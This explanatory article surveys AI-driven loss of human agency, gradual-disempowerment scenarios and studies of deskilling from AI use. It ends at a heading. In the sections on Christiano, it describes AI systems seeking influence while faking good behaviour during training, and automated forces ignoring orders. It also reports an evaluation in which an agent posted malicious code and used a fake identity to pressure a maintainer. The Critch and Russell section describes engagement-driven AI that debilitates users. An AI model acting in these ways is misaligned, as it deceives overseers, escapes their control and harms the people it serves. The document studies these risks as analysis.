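# Loss of human agency and the argument that AI could gradually disempower humanity

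## What losing agency means for a person and for a society

Loss of human agency is a category of AI risk that covers two different worries. People who rely on AI may lose skills, judgement or the habit of deciding for themselves. Humanity as a whole could also lose control of its economy, culture and governments, even if no AI system ever seizes power. Agency here means the ability to form one's own judgements and act on them effectively, and both people and societies can have more or less of it.

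A person can lose agency in a very ordinary task. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who wants to clear a local forest. A resident who values the forest but has no time to write asks an AI system to draft a public comment. If the draft misstates the resident's position and is submitted anyway, the authorities receive a view that isn't the resident's. The loss is small, and the resident can still write the next comment unaided. But people hand over a great many such tasks, and the question is whether enough of these cases could end in humanity losing control.

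In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues named the collective outcome "gradual disempowerment", a step-by-step and eventually irreversible loss of influence over the systems humanity depends on. Their account, one of three main ones, starts from AI outcompeting people for jobs and other roles. Connecting a badly drafted letter to that loss of control takes further argument.

### One category, two kinds of harm

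The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* is a public database of more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks. Its category 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", covers both people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions "that diminish human control and autonomy". As a result, people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled".

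All of those results happen to individuals. The phrase about human control is broader, and the definition doesn't specify whose control it means. It covers both a person who lets an app plan every weekend and a parliament that lets a model write the budget. Grouping these two harms is reasonable in a classification, but it isn't evidence that the first leads to the second.

The database also covers part of the collective worry elsewhere. It puts job automation, the concentration of power and the falling value of human effort in a separate socioeconomic domain, and gives emotional dependence and misplaced trust their own entry, 5.1. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), who built the classification, note in *The AI Risk Repository* that its domains overlap and that some risks span several.

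Experts seem unsure how much weight the personal harms deserve. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about the same 24 categories. Overreliance, the neighbouring category 5.1, ranked eighth when everyone picked their top three concerns but twentieth for severity, which specialists rated only for risks within their expertise. Saeri and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the gap. Overreliance may be more familiar to people outside the field, or the severity scale, which used thresholds for deaths, dollars and damage to institutions, may have been poorly suited to measuring a slow loss of judgement.

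The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, distinguishes two parts of a person's autonomy. Authenticity is having values and motives that are really one's own, and agency, in a narrower sense, is being able and free to act on one's choices. Competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both. The resident in the forest example keeps authentic values and full competence but loses agency in this narrower sense.

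A society's agency is harder to define than a person's because a society has no single mind whose judgement could fail. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, analyse it using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a matter if its members agree. In a committee of five that votes by majority, the smallest decisive coalitions have three members, and there are ten of them. If AI systems hold two of the five seats, only one of those ten coalitions is all human, and if they hold three, no all-human majority is possible.

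Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. The end state in their model is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so researchers need the membership measure to tell whether people have lost power to AI or to another person.

People can lose seats to AI systems by leaving the deciding group or by having AI systems join it. They can also lose influence through agenda control, which counting seats would not reveal. If a model shortlists three building sites out of thirty, five human committee members still hold every vote, but they never see the other twenty-seven sites.

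### Deskilling, delegation and displacement

Deskilling is one of three things that can happen when an AI system takes over a task. A person's ability weakens, or never develops, because a machine does the work. One study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that, three months after clinicians began using AI support, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%.

Delegation means handing over a task or decision, whether or not the person loses any skill by doing so. The resident delegated the public comment but can still write as well as before.

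Displacement occurs when AI replaces people in a role, so that an institution no longer needs their work or consent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes organisations handing lending, hiring and legal decisions to AI systems. A bank that replaces its loan officers in this way has displaced them even if they all remain excellent judges of credit. Applicants also lose an official who might have argued their case inside the bank.

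Skill and employment don't have to move in the same direction. According to research covered in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automating the more expert tasks in a job tends to lower the skill it requires, which opens it to more workers at lower wages. Automating the novice tasks tends to raise the skill requirement and wages but reduce the number of jobs. An argument that moves from clinicians' detection rates to banks that need no staff therefore has to show how the loss of skill leads to the loss of jobs.

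### Structural risk

Nobody in these examples means any harm, and the software may do exactly what its makers intended. Such cases fit badly into the two categories of risk, misuse and accident, that *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described as prevailing in the field at the time. Misuse covered people using AI unethically, such as by faking a video to disrupt politics. Accident covered systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings. Both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed.

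Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third perspective, which they called structural. Structural risk arises from incentives and the interactions of many actors, and it can cause harm even when no system is faulty and no user has bad intentions. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. The railways worked as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped cause a war that many governments entered for defensive reasons, though historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

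Ordinary accidents can be hard to separate from harms caused by incentives. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the crash an ordinary accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Both better engineering and different incentives might have helped.

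If changing one actor's behaviour would remove most of the danger, the risk is mainly one of misuse or accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that when a risk is structural, such a change often leaves the danger about the same, much as the steepness of a slope matters more to an avalanche than the event that sets it off.

When applied to agency, the test separates the personal level from the collective one fairly sharply. A clinician who regularly reads scans without AI can protect their own skill. But a bank that keeps its loan officers may lose business to cheaper rivals, and the officers then lose their jobs anyway. Grey and Segerie call this kind of risk systemic, and they include human "enfeeblement" in it for a similar reason, because each act of delegation looks sensible to the person making it while dependence builds up across all of them.

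### When losing a skill matters

People gave up skills to machines long before AI, often with no regret, so a definition of disempowerment needs some way of telling harmless losses from harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues offer one in the concept of situational disempowerment, which they devised in order to study 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that any of the following holds:

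1. their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. their value judgements are not true to their own values;
3. their actions go against their values.

Each of these can go wrong in the forest example. An AI system might mislead the resident into thinking the forest is degraded scrubland. It might describe the forest accurately but press the resident to rank economic growth above conservation, against the resident's deeper values. Or it might draft a comment that argues for the side the resident opposes.

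The definition concerns what happens to a person rather than what they can do. It is also broader than loss of agency in one respect, because it counts a false belief even when the person acts on it freely and effectively.

Deskilling does not necessarily disempower people, because outcomes and abilities are separate. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains access to GPS. That person still knows where they are and can go where they want. They argue that deskilling disempowers someone only when the lost skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what they value, or acting on those values.

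This condition seems right for a single traveller, but that depends on the skill. Grey and Segerie, by contrast, say that GPS has diminished people's spatial reasoning, and they expect AI to do the same to writing, analysis and decision-making. Celestial navigation is a specialised technique with a good substitute, whereas spatial reasoning is a general ability that people use for much else, including noticing that the GPS has sent them the wrong way. Most of the disagreement over whether AI deskilling is harmful is probably about whether the skills being lost are more like celestial navigation or spatial reasoning.

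The condition also applies to one person at a time. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars loses little while satellite navigation works, but a fleet in which every sailor has forgotten has no fallback if the satellites fail. Whether a loss disempowers a society can therefore depend on how many people share it. The definition was built for single conversations and was not meant to capture this.

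### Five steps from personal to collective loss

None of these authors sets out a complete route from individual reliance to humanity losing control. Their separate claims do suggest one, and it can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. AI use weakens people's skill or judgement.
2. What weakens includes the abilities people need to check AI systems or to steer institutions.
3. The loss is so widespread that too few capable people remain.
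4. Institutions can run without human work or consent.
5. People do not notice what is happening, or cannot reverse it.

The second step plays roughly the same role for society as Sharma and colleagues' condition plays for a person. Celestial navigation passes only the first step. The clinicians' case also passes the second, because a doctor who has become worse at finding tumours unaided is also less able to notice when the AI system misses one.

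The third step extends the argument from individuals to populations, and heavy use of AI is not enough to establish it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI by the middle of 2025, up from 30% the previous December, but these figures measure adoption, not lost ability. A society also needs only enough people in the right positions who can audit an AI system, rather than a whole population that can.

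One economic model, which MIT has summarised, describes how the convenience of AI for individuals could erode the skills and knowledge that a society shares. In the model, people who get good answers from AI put less effort into learning, and shared knowledge depends on that learning. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, but very accurate AI makes them worse off, and the model has a tipping point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the possibility that individual losses accumulate and cross such thresholds "highly speculative" and says that methods for measuring it are lacking.

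The fourth step is displacement, and it does not follow from the first three. Saeri and colleagues relay the argument that today's distribution of power rests on economies, states and cultures needing human labour, thought and consent. If AI can substitute for these, then withholding labour, choosing what to buy and voting may all lose some of their force. But workers' power to strike depends on whether their employer can replace them, however skilled they are. Deskilling may speed up displacement by making people worse value than the machine, but displacement doesn't require it, so the route from personal to collective loss looks weakest here.

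The first step may not be necessary either. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they have to compete with autonomous AI systems. If those teams outperform unaided people but their work doesn't express their human members' values, economically and culturally important work could drift away from what people care about, even if nobody on the teams has lost any ability.

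The last step would make the loss permanent. In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux expects no dramatic moment that would alert people. Thousands or millions of reasonable delegations could add up to a situation in which "no human is really deciding anything". Boudreaux suggests watching trends instead, such as how often people override an AI recommendation and how much time they have to decide.

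Boudreaux also gives three reasons why people might be unable to regain control. AI systems already in control would have to hand power back. Removing them from every structure in which they had become embedded would be costly and complicated. And people might no longer have the expertise to take over. Deskilling, which comes at the start of the route, could therefore also make the loss of control harder to reverse. Even if displacement alone had caused that loss, the skills people had kept would help determine whether they could regain control.

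## Three accounts of how humanity could gradually lose control

The three main accounts of gradual loss of control appeared in 2019, 2023 and 2025. All three describe humanity losing control through decisions that look ordinary at the time. They differ on what drives the process, but none starts with people losing skills.

### Christiano: goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano is an AI safety researcher who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he rejected the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. The first part of his account starts with institutions' existing tendency to chase whatever they can measure.

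Christiano gives the example of a voter called Bob. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages get Bob to vote for Alice. Trial and error won't help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because he has no quick way to measure that. Machine learning makes persuasion much easier, since it can search through an enormous number of strategies, but it does far less to help Bob decide.

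People try to use this power through proxy goals, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want. A police force might use reported crime as a proxy for actual crime. Over time the two diverge, and the force improves its numbers by suppressing complaints, hiding its failures and manipulating the public. Christiano expects companies to behave similarly, eventually making most of their profits by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators and stealing outright. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world.

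For a while people can keep up by spotting these problems and improving the proxies. As the systems grow more complex, this work becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people automate it too, which requires another measurable goal. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

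In this story, people could think as well as they do today and still lose influence, because machines would reason better. The argument comes closest to describing a personal loss when it turns to manipulation, since Christiano expects lawmaking to end up undermining people's ability to perceive problems. That would count as situational disempowerment in Sharma and colleagues' sense because it leaves people with false beliefs, but it doesn't require anyone to lose a skill.

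The second part concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out huge numbers of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps the ones that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well, because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. Developers therefore can't tell from a high score what a system is pursuing. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, which suggests that influence-seekers might be common. But training changes systems gradually, and it might settle on a system that roughly does what people want before any system is sophisticated enough to fake it.

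Overseers can find and remove influence-seekers only while they understand more than the systems they are checking. After that they need AI to do the checking, and the AI checkers may also seek influence. Eventually society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures, or military leaders might issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

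Christiano found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand such a failure without a large and expensive effort to depend less on machines. Any skills people had kept would help them recover, but losing skills doesn't cause the failure.

In the comments under the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that stories like this one hide the role of force. Shulman thought they mislead readers into believing that no robot army ever seizes the world, when AI systems with bad proxies or a drive for influence would end up controlling military power and expropriating humanity. Christiano agreed that the post had miscommunicated the end state and that robot armies are an important aspect of its second part. But Christiano thought the decisive loss comes earlier, while everything still looks fine, and that an army arriving afterwards would only confirm it. That earlier period might last only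 about a year.

This exchange makes gradual loss of control look more like a possible first stage of takeover than an alternative to it. Another commenter doubted that one would lead to the other, arguing that the AI systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another instead.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth and that people would be about as able to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano put the odds at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. Two months earlier, Christiano had given a figure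 of 15% over three years in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). The lower figure allowed for the chance that developers or governments would slow down, so the two aren't directly comparable.

The central worry from 2019 remains. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and Christiano thinks this could motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. In the lecture, he described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. When a human maintainer got in the way, Field reports, the agent created a second identity to pose as a user and argue that the request was reasonable. Competition also remains a factor. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano describes developers pressing on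 because someone else will if they don't.

Christiano's view has changed most on speed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual take-off. Christiano now thinks that within six months of AI fully automating AI research, the field could make more algorithmic progress than in nearly a decade. Christiano allowed for this in the 2019 post, writing that with fast enough progress, the same problems would play out inside an AI lab rather than across the world.

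Deskilling matters less in the faster version. An individual's skill may slip within a few months, as the clinicians' ability to detect tumours did, but that is hardly enough time for a whole profession to stop training people.

### Critch and Russell: companies that no longer need people

Many discussions of AI catastrophe assume a single system with the wrong goals. The computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell wanted a classification that would also catch harms for which nobody in particular is responsible. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort large-scale harms from AI by asking a series of questions about the people who made it:

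1. Is one unified group accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did its creators expect it to have a major impact? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, they showed wilful indifference.
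5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If so, this is state weaponisation, and if not, criminal weaponisation.

Diffusion of responsibility largely overlaps with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk. Critch and Russell's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage, which they can't do in Critch and Russell's fictional example, the "production web".

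The scenario begins with competing technology companies selling "management assistant" software, which analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover it can do almost all their work. One company builds a version that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any human job more quickly and cheaply than people can.

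At this stage most people are better off. Products get cheaper, quality of life improves in almost every country, and some workers who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire. Companies that keep human staff can't match their rivals' prices, and almost every company eventually automates fully or closes. Automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without outside input.

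The companies pursue a blend of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. Government auditors look for records that a person could follow and find very few. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, their facilities are too secure, and too necessary for basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The companies then deplete farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. At best, people organise a shutdown and endure decades of deprivation, possibly with famine. At worst, they go to war with the companies or die out before they can defend themselves.

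Critch and Russell attribute this outcome to two competitive pressures. Institutions automate internally to act faster, and they prefer automated trading partners because those deals are faster too. Once automated companies can rely on each other for trade, they no longer need people as workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. People might have stopped the process earlier, but they couldn't agree on when to slow down or by how much.

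Like the bank's loan officers, managers in this story lose their jobs but keep their abilities. Critch and Russell do include lost ability in one of their analogies, which describes ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants eventually lose the ability to digest other foods, and end up protecting the trees because they have nothing else to eat. Critch and Russell use the ants to show how hard it might be to give up AI once people depend on it to survive. This only partly resembles deskilling, because people could depend on the web's goods and still remember how to farm.

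Personal dependence plays a larger part in some of their other stories. In "The Corrupt Mediator", neighbouring governments use AI software to negotiate laws and treaties. The software learns to maximise engagement, which its makers treat as a sign of good performance. It keeps settling small disputes, which pleases officials, while making the agreements between their governments ever more complex. The governments come to depend on it for foreign affairs, trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent. The diplomats' task becomes too complicated to do without the software, though Critch and Russell don't say that the diplomats get worse at diplomacy.

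Critch and Russell call the general pattern "racketeering". An AI system rewarded for engagement might learn to create problems that make its user rely on it more, for example by debilitating the user. Training would then actively encourage deskilling, which makes deskilling a more direct cause here than anywhere else in the three accounts. However, they present this as a possibility in principle and offer no case of a system that has done it.

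Critch and Russell describe a similar route from personal to collective harm when they argue for regulation, using lead in food as an example. Small amounts of lead can slowly damage people's mental health without anyone noticing it in a single meal. If enough people were harmed, institutions that depend on mentally healthy members could break down. Governments avoid this by regulating food, and Critch and Russell want comparable oversight of algorithms. The comparison shows how small individual losses could add up, but it doesn't establish that AI use causes such losses.

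### Kulveit and colleagues: systems that stop needing human cooperation

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the worry from companies to culture and the state. Their paper, which also appeared as a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, makes six claims:

1. People influence large societal systems such as economies and governments, which serve human preferences fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees that they will.
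2. Two things keep these systems serving people: deliberate acts such as voting, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely on people less, both of these weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can spread.
6. If they drift far enough together, people could lose any real influence over resources and outcomes, and perhaps the means to survive.

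The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate acts "explicit alignment" and the need for human participation "implicit alignment". They think people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen it missing.

In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People spend their wages on what they want, which gives companies a reason to produce things like coffee. If AI replaces human labour, most people lose the wages they spend, and companies have less reason to cater to them. Wages could be a misleading warning sign, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, they rise at first as AI spreads and then collapse before automation is complete.

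The part of their argument closest to deskilling is what they call anticipatory disinvestment. When firms and individuals expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to spend time and money learning to do it, even if AI can't do it yet. For example, a law firm might stop training junior lawyers because it expects AI to draft its contracts in five years. Five years later it would have few people who could draft them, so its expectation would have helped make it dependent on the AI, whether or not the AI was any good.

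Usually people lose a skill because a machine already does the task, as when someone leans on a chatbot. The law firm's juniors never learn the task because a machine might do it later, and their lack of skill then makes it more likely that they will be displaced. Kulveit and colleagues list this effect as one of four pressures towards automating the economy, along with competition between firms, the ease of copying AI systems, and regulation that burdens human labour more than AI.

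States also need people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on AI profits to today's "rentier states", which depend more on income such as oil revenues than on taxes. Such governments can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal, and citizens who pay no tax tend to be less engaged in politics. Rentier states are some evidence that governments become less answerable when they need their citizens less. But the comparison probably understates the danger, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. A state with an automated army and police force wouldn't have that limit.

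In culture, harmful ideas used to be limited because beliefs that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when that community failed. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, harmful ideas might survive regardless of the damage they do to people.

All of this could end in relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but lose their share of influence, and the economy may appear to be booming. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. A society in relative disempowerment might see little to object to, which is part of why it would be hard to stop at that stage.

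Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state may not rescue people from an unhealthy economy, because influence between societal systems can run either way, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to sway both governments and public attitudes. They also describe a "shifted burden," which can arise even when the state succeeds. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the profits from AI to pay everyone an income. People have money again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes, which leaves them more exposed if the government stops serving their interests.

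### How much depends on lost skills

Each account would hold even if nobody lost any skills. Christiano's proxies would still drift away from what people want, Critch and Russell's automated companies would undercut human ones, and Kulveit and colleagues' states would need fewer taxpayers and soldiers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar gradual-disempowerment scenario, in which widespread use of capable AI displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs.

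Deskilling is therefore at most a contributing cause, as it is in the law firm's case.

The accounts disagree more about whether building AI that tries to do what its users intend would solve the problem. Christiano describes what happens if developers fail to build such AI. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose control even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks, because the operators themselves are responding to competition. If they are right, solving the technical problem would still leave much of the danger.

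All three works offer arguments and scenarios rather than findings from data. Such work can show that ordinary incentives might lead to a loss of control without anyone planning it, and which assumptions that conclusion depends on. For example, the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Kulveit and colleagues' account depends on uninterrupted AI progress.

The argument can't show how likely the outcome is. Critch has put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI at 50%. Christiano has given percentages for takeover, but he describes them as subjective beliefs and doesn't claim to have a model that produces them. The American GDP figures show how far the economy relies on people now, but they can't establish whether AI will end that reliance.

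## What studies of individual AI users have found

Researchers can test the first of the five steps, that AI use weakens people's skill or judgement, far more directly than they can test a scenario about the whole economy. The simplest method is to give an AI system to some people but not others, then test everyone without it. In most of these experiments, the people who had the AI do worse on the test, though how much worse depends on what they asked it to do.

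### Experiments with and without AI help

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes, a second with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer.

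Students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group, but scored 17% lower on a later test without the chatbot. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems, and its safeguards largely removed the harm. However, KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that their test scores only matched those of students who had practised alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly overestimated how much both chatbots helped students learn. The trial covered one subject at one school, and it can't establish whether the GPT Base students later caught up.

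Much shorter exposure to AI can also worsen people's performance once it is removed. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, using fractions and reading comprehension. In the first, participants did twelve fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. The AI group also skipped 20%, compared with 11% in the control group, although wrong answers carried no penalty. Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence.

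Part of that gap may have come from how participants were selected. The first experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying. The second experiment instead screened everyone with an unaided pretest, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

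Most of the remaining harm was to participants who had asked the AI for answers. They made up 61% of the AI group and solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who reported not using the AI solved 89%. The groups had similar pretest scores, but participants chose how to use the AI, so some of the difference may reflect how willing they were to make an effort.

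Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar pattern among software developers in a trial at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none had used before. Half had an AI assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. All the developers then took a quiz without AI. The assisted developers averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the trial. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes interacting with the assistant.

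The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging, the skill developers need to catch an AI system's mistakes. Developers without AI ran into a median of three errors and had to fix them, while those with AI ran into one. Four developers who delegated all the coding to AI averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took about two and a half minutes longer. This difference may suggest why some developers learned more, but the groups are too small to establish the reason.

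The trial lasted only about an hour, and the developers earned a flat fee, so they had less reason to learn Trio than if their job had required it. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents that write code on their own, because these require even less from the user.

Their pilot studies unexpectedly suggested that delegating to AI has become habitual. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, participants asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was no longer available.

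In most of these experiments, people failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had. The Turkish students were still learning the material, and the developers were new to Trio. The fractions experiment is the exception, because participants had to show in a pretest that they could already do fractions. Those who took answers from the AI scored 11 percentage points lower than they had in the pretest, while the control group's scores barely changed. Copying answers for 15 minutes is unlikely to have erased their knowledge of fractions. They had probably missed the practice that everyone else got, or had stopped expecting to make an effort.

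### Doctors, support agents and programmers

Researchers have to study people at work to find out whether experts lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported the drop in clinicians' unaided tumour detection. The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

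Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before clinics introduced AI with 648 such colonoscopies in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below their rate before it was introduced, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated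 the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. A change in patients or workload could produce similar figures.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

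Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Their results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost attention more than ability, because people look less carefully when they are used to having AI look for them. That loss would be easier to reverse, but only if hospitals sometimes took the AI away.

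The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss of skill. Its less experienced doctors had about two years to improve through ordinary practice, and some of them performed very few procedures in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

The best evidence that people can learn from AI at work comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents who gained access to an AI assistant at different times. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

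Software outages then let the researchers see how agents coped without the assistant. According to Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the study, agents worked more efficiently during outages than they had before they used the AI. The effect was strongest among those who had followed its suggestions most closely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) adds that low-skill agents began to communicate more like high-skill ones.

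This is almost the opposite of the fractions result, where the people who relied most on the AI learned least. The type of work may explain the difference. Support agents meet similar problems repeatedly and have to use each suggestion in a conversation with a customer, so following the AI gives them practice, whereas copying the answer to a fraction problem gives very little. But outages are short, and agents also improve with experience, so the study can't establish how well they would do after months without AI.

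*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested that AI was replacing their own work tended to improve more slowly, but this didn't hold for those linked to the rosters of two major programming competitions. One possible explanation is that these competitions test people without AI, and so select those who used it to practise more effectively. It's not possible to tell from these records whether this is right, because the programmers chose for themselves how to use AI.

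### What users say about themselves

Surveys cover a wider range of work, but they depend on people judging their own thinking. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, 319 knowledge workers reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. Another survey linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking. Shen and Tamkin mention both and caution that such surveys may not capture what AI causes. Less effort also doesn't necessarily mean less ability. People who use calculators put less effort into arithmetic, but only a test without the calculator would show whether they had become worse at it.

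Many users believe AI has made them more capable. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency. One parent in Singapore, for instance, had used AI to learn enough about a son's autism to judge whether clinicians were worth their fees.

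This may not be evidence against the first step. Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, warn that people who feel capable may not be. One participant asked a chatbot to build an investor presentation, and it failed ten hours before the meeting, after repeated messages that the work was nearly done. The participant kept using it because the overall gains seemed larger than one failure. Another felt better at data analysis but had to resist asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

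The sample also included only people who had kept using AI every day, so it left out anyone who had felt diminished by it and stopped. Participants reported fewer gains in dealing with large institutions than in other parts of life, and rarely felt they had any power over how AI would affect society.

### Records of real conversations

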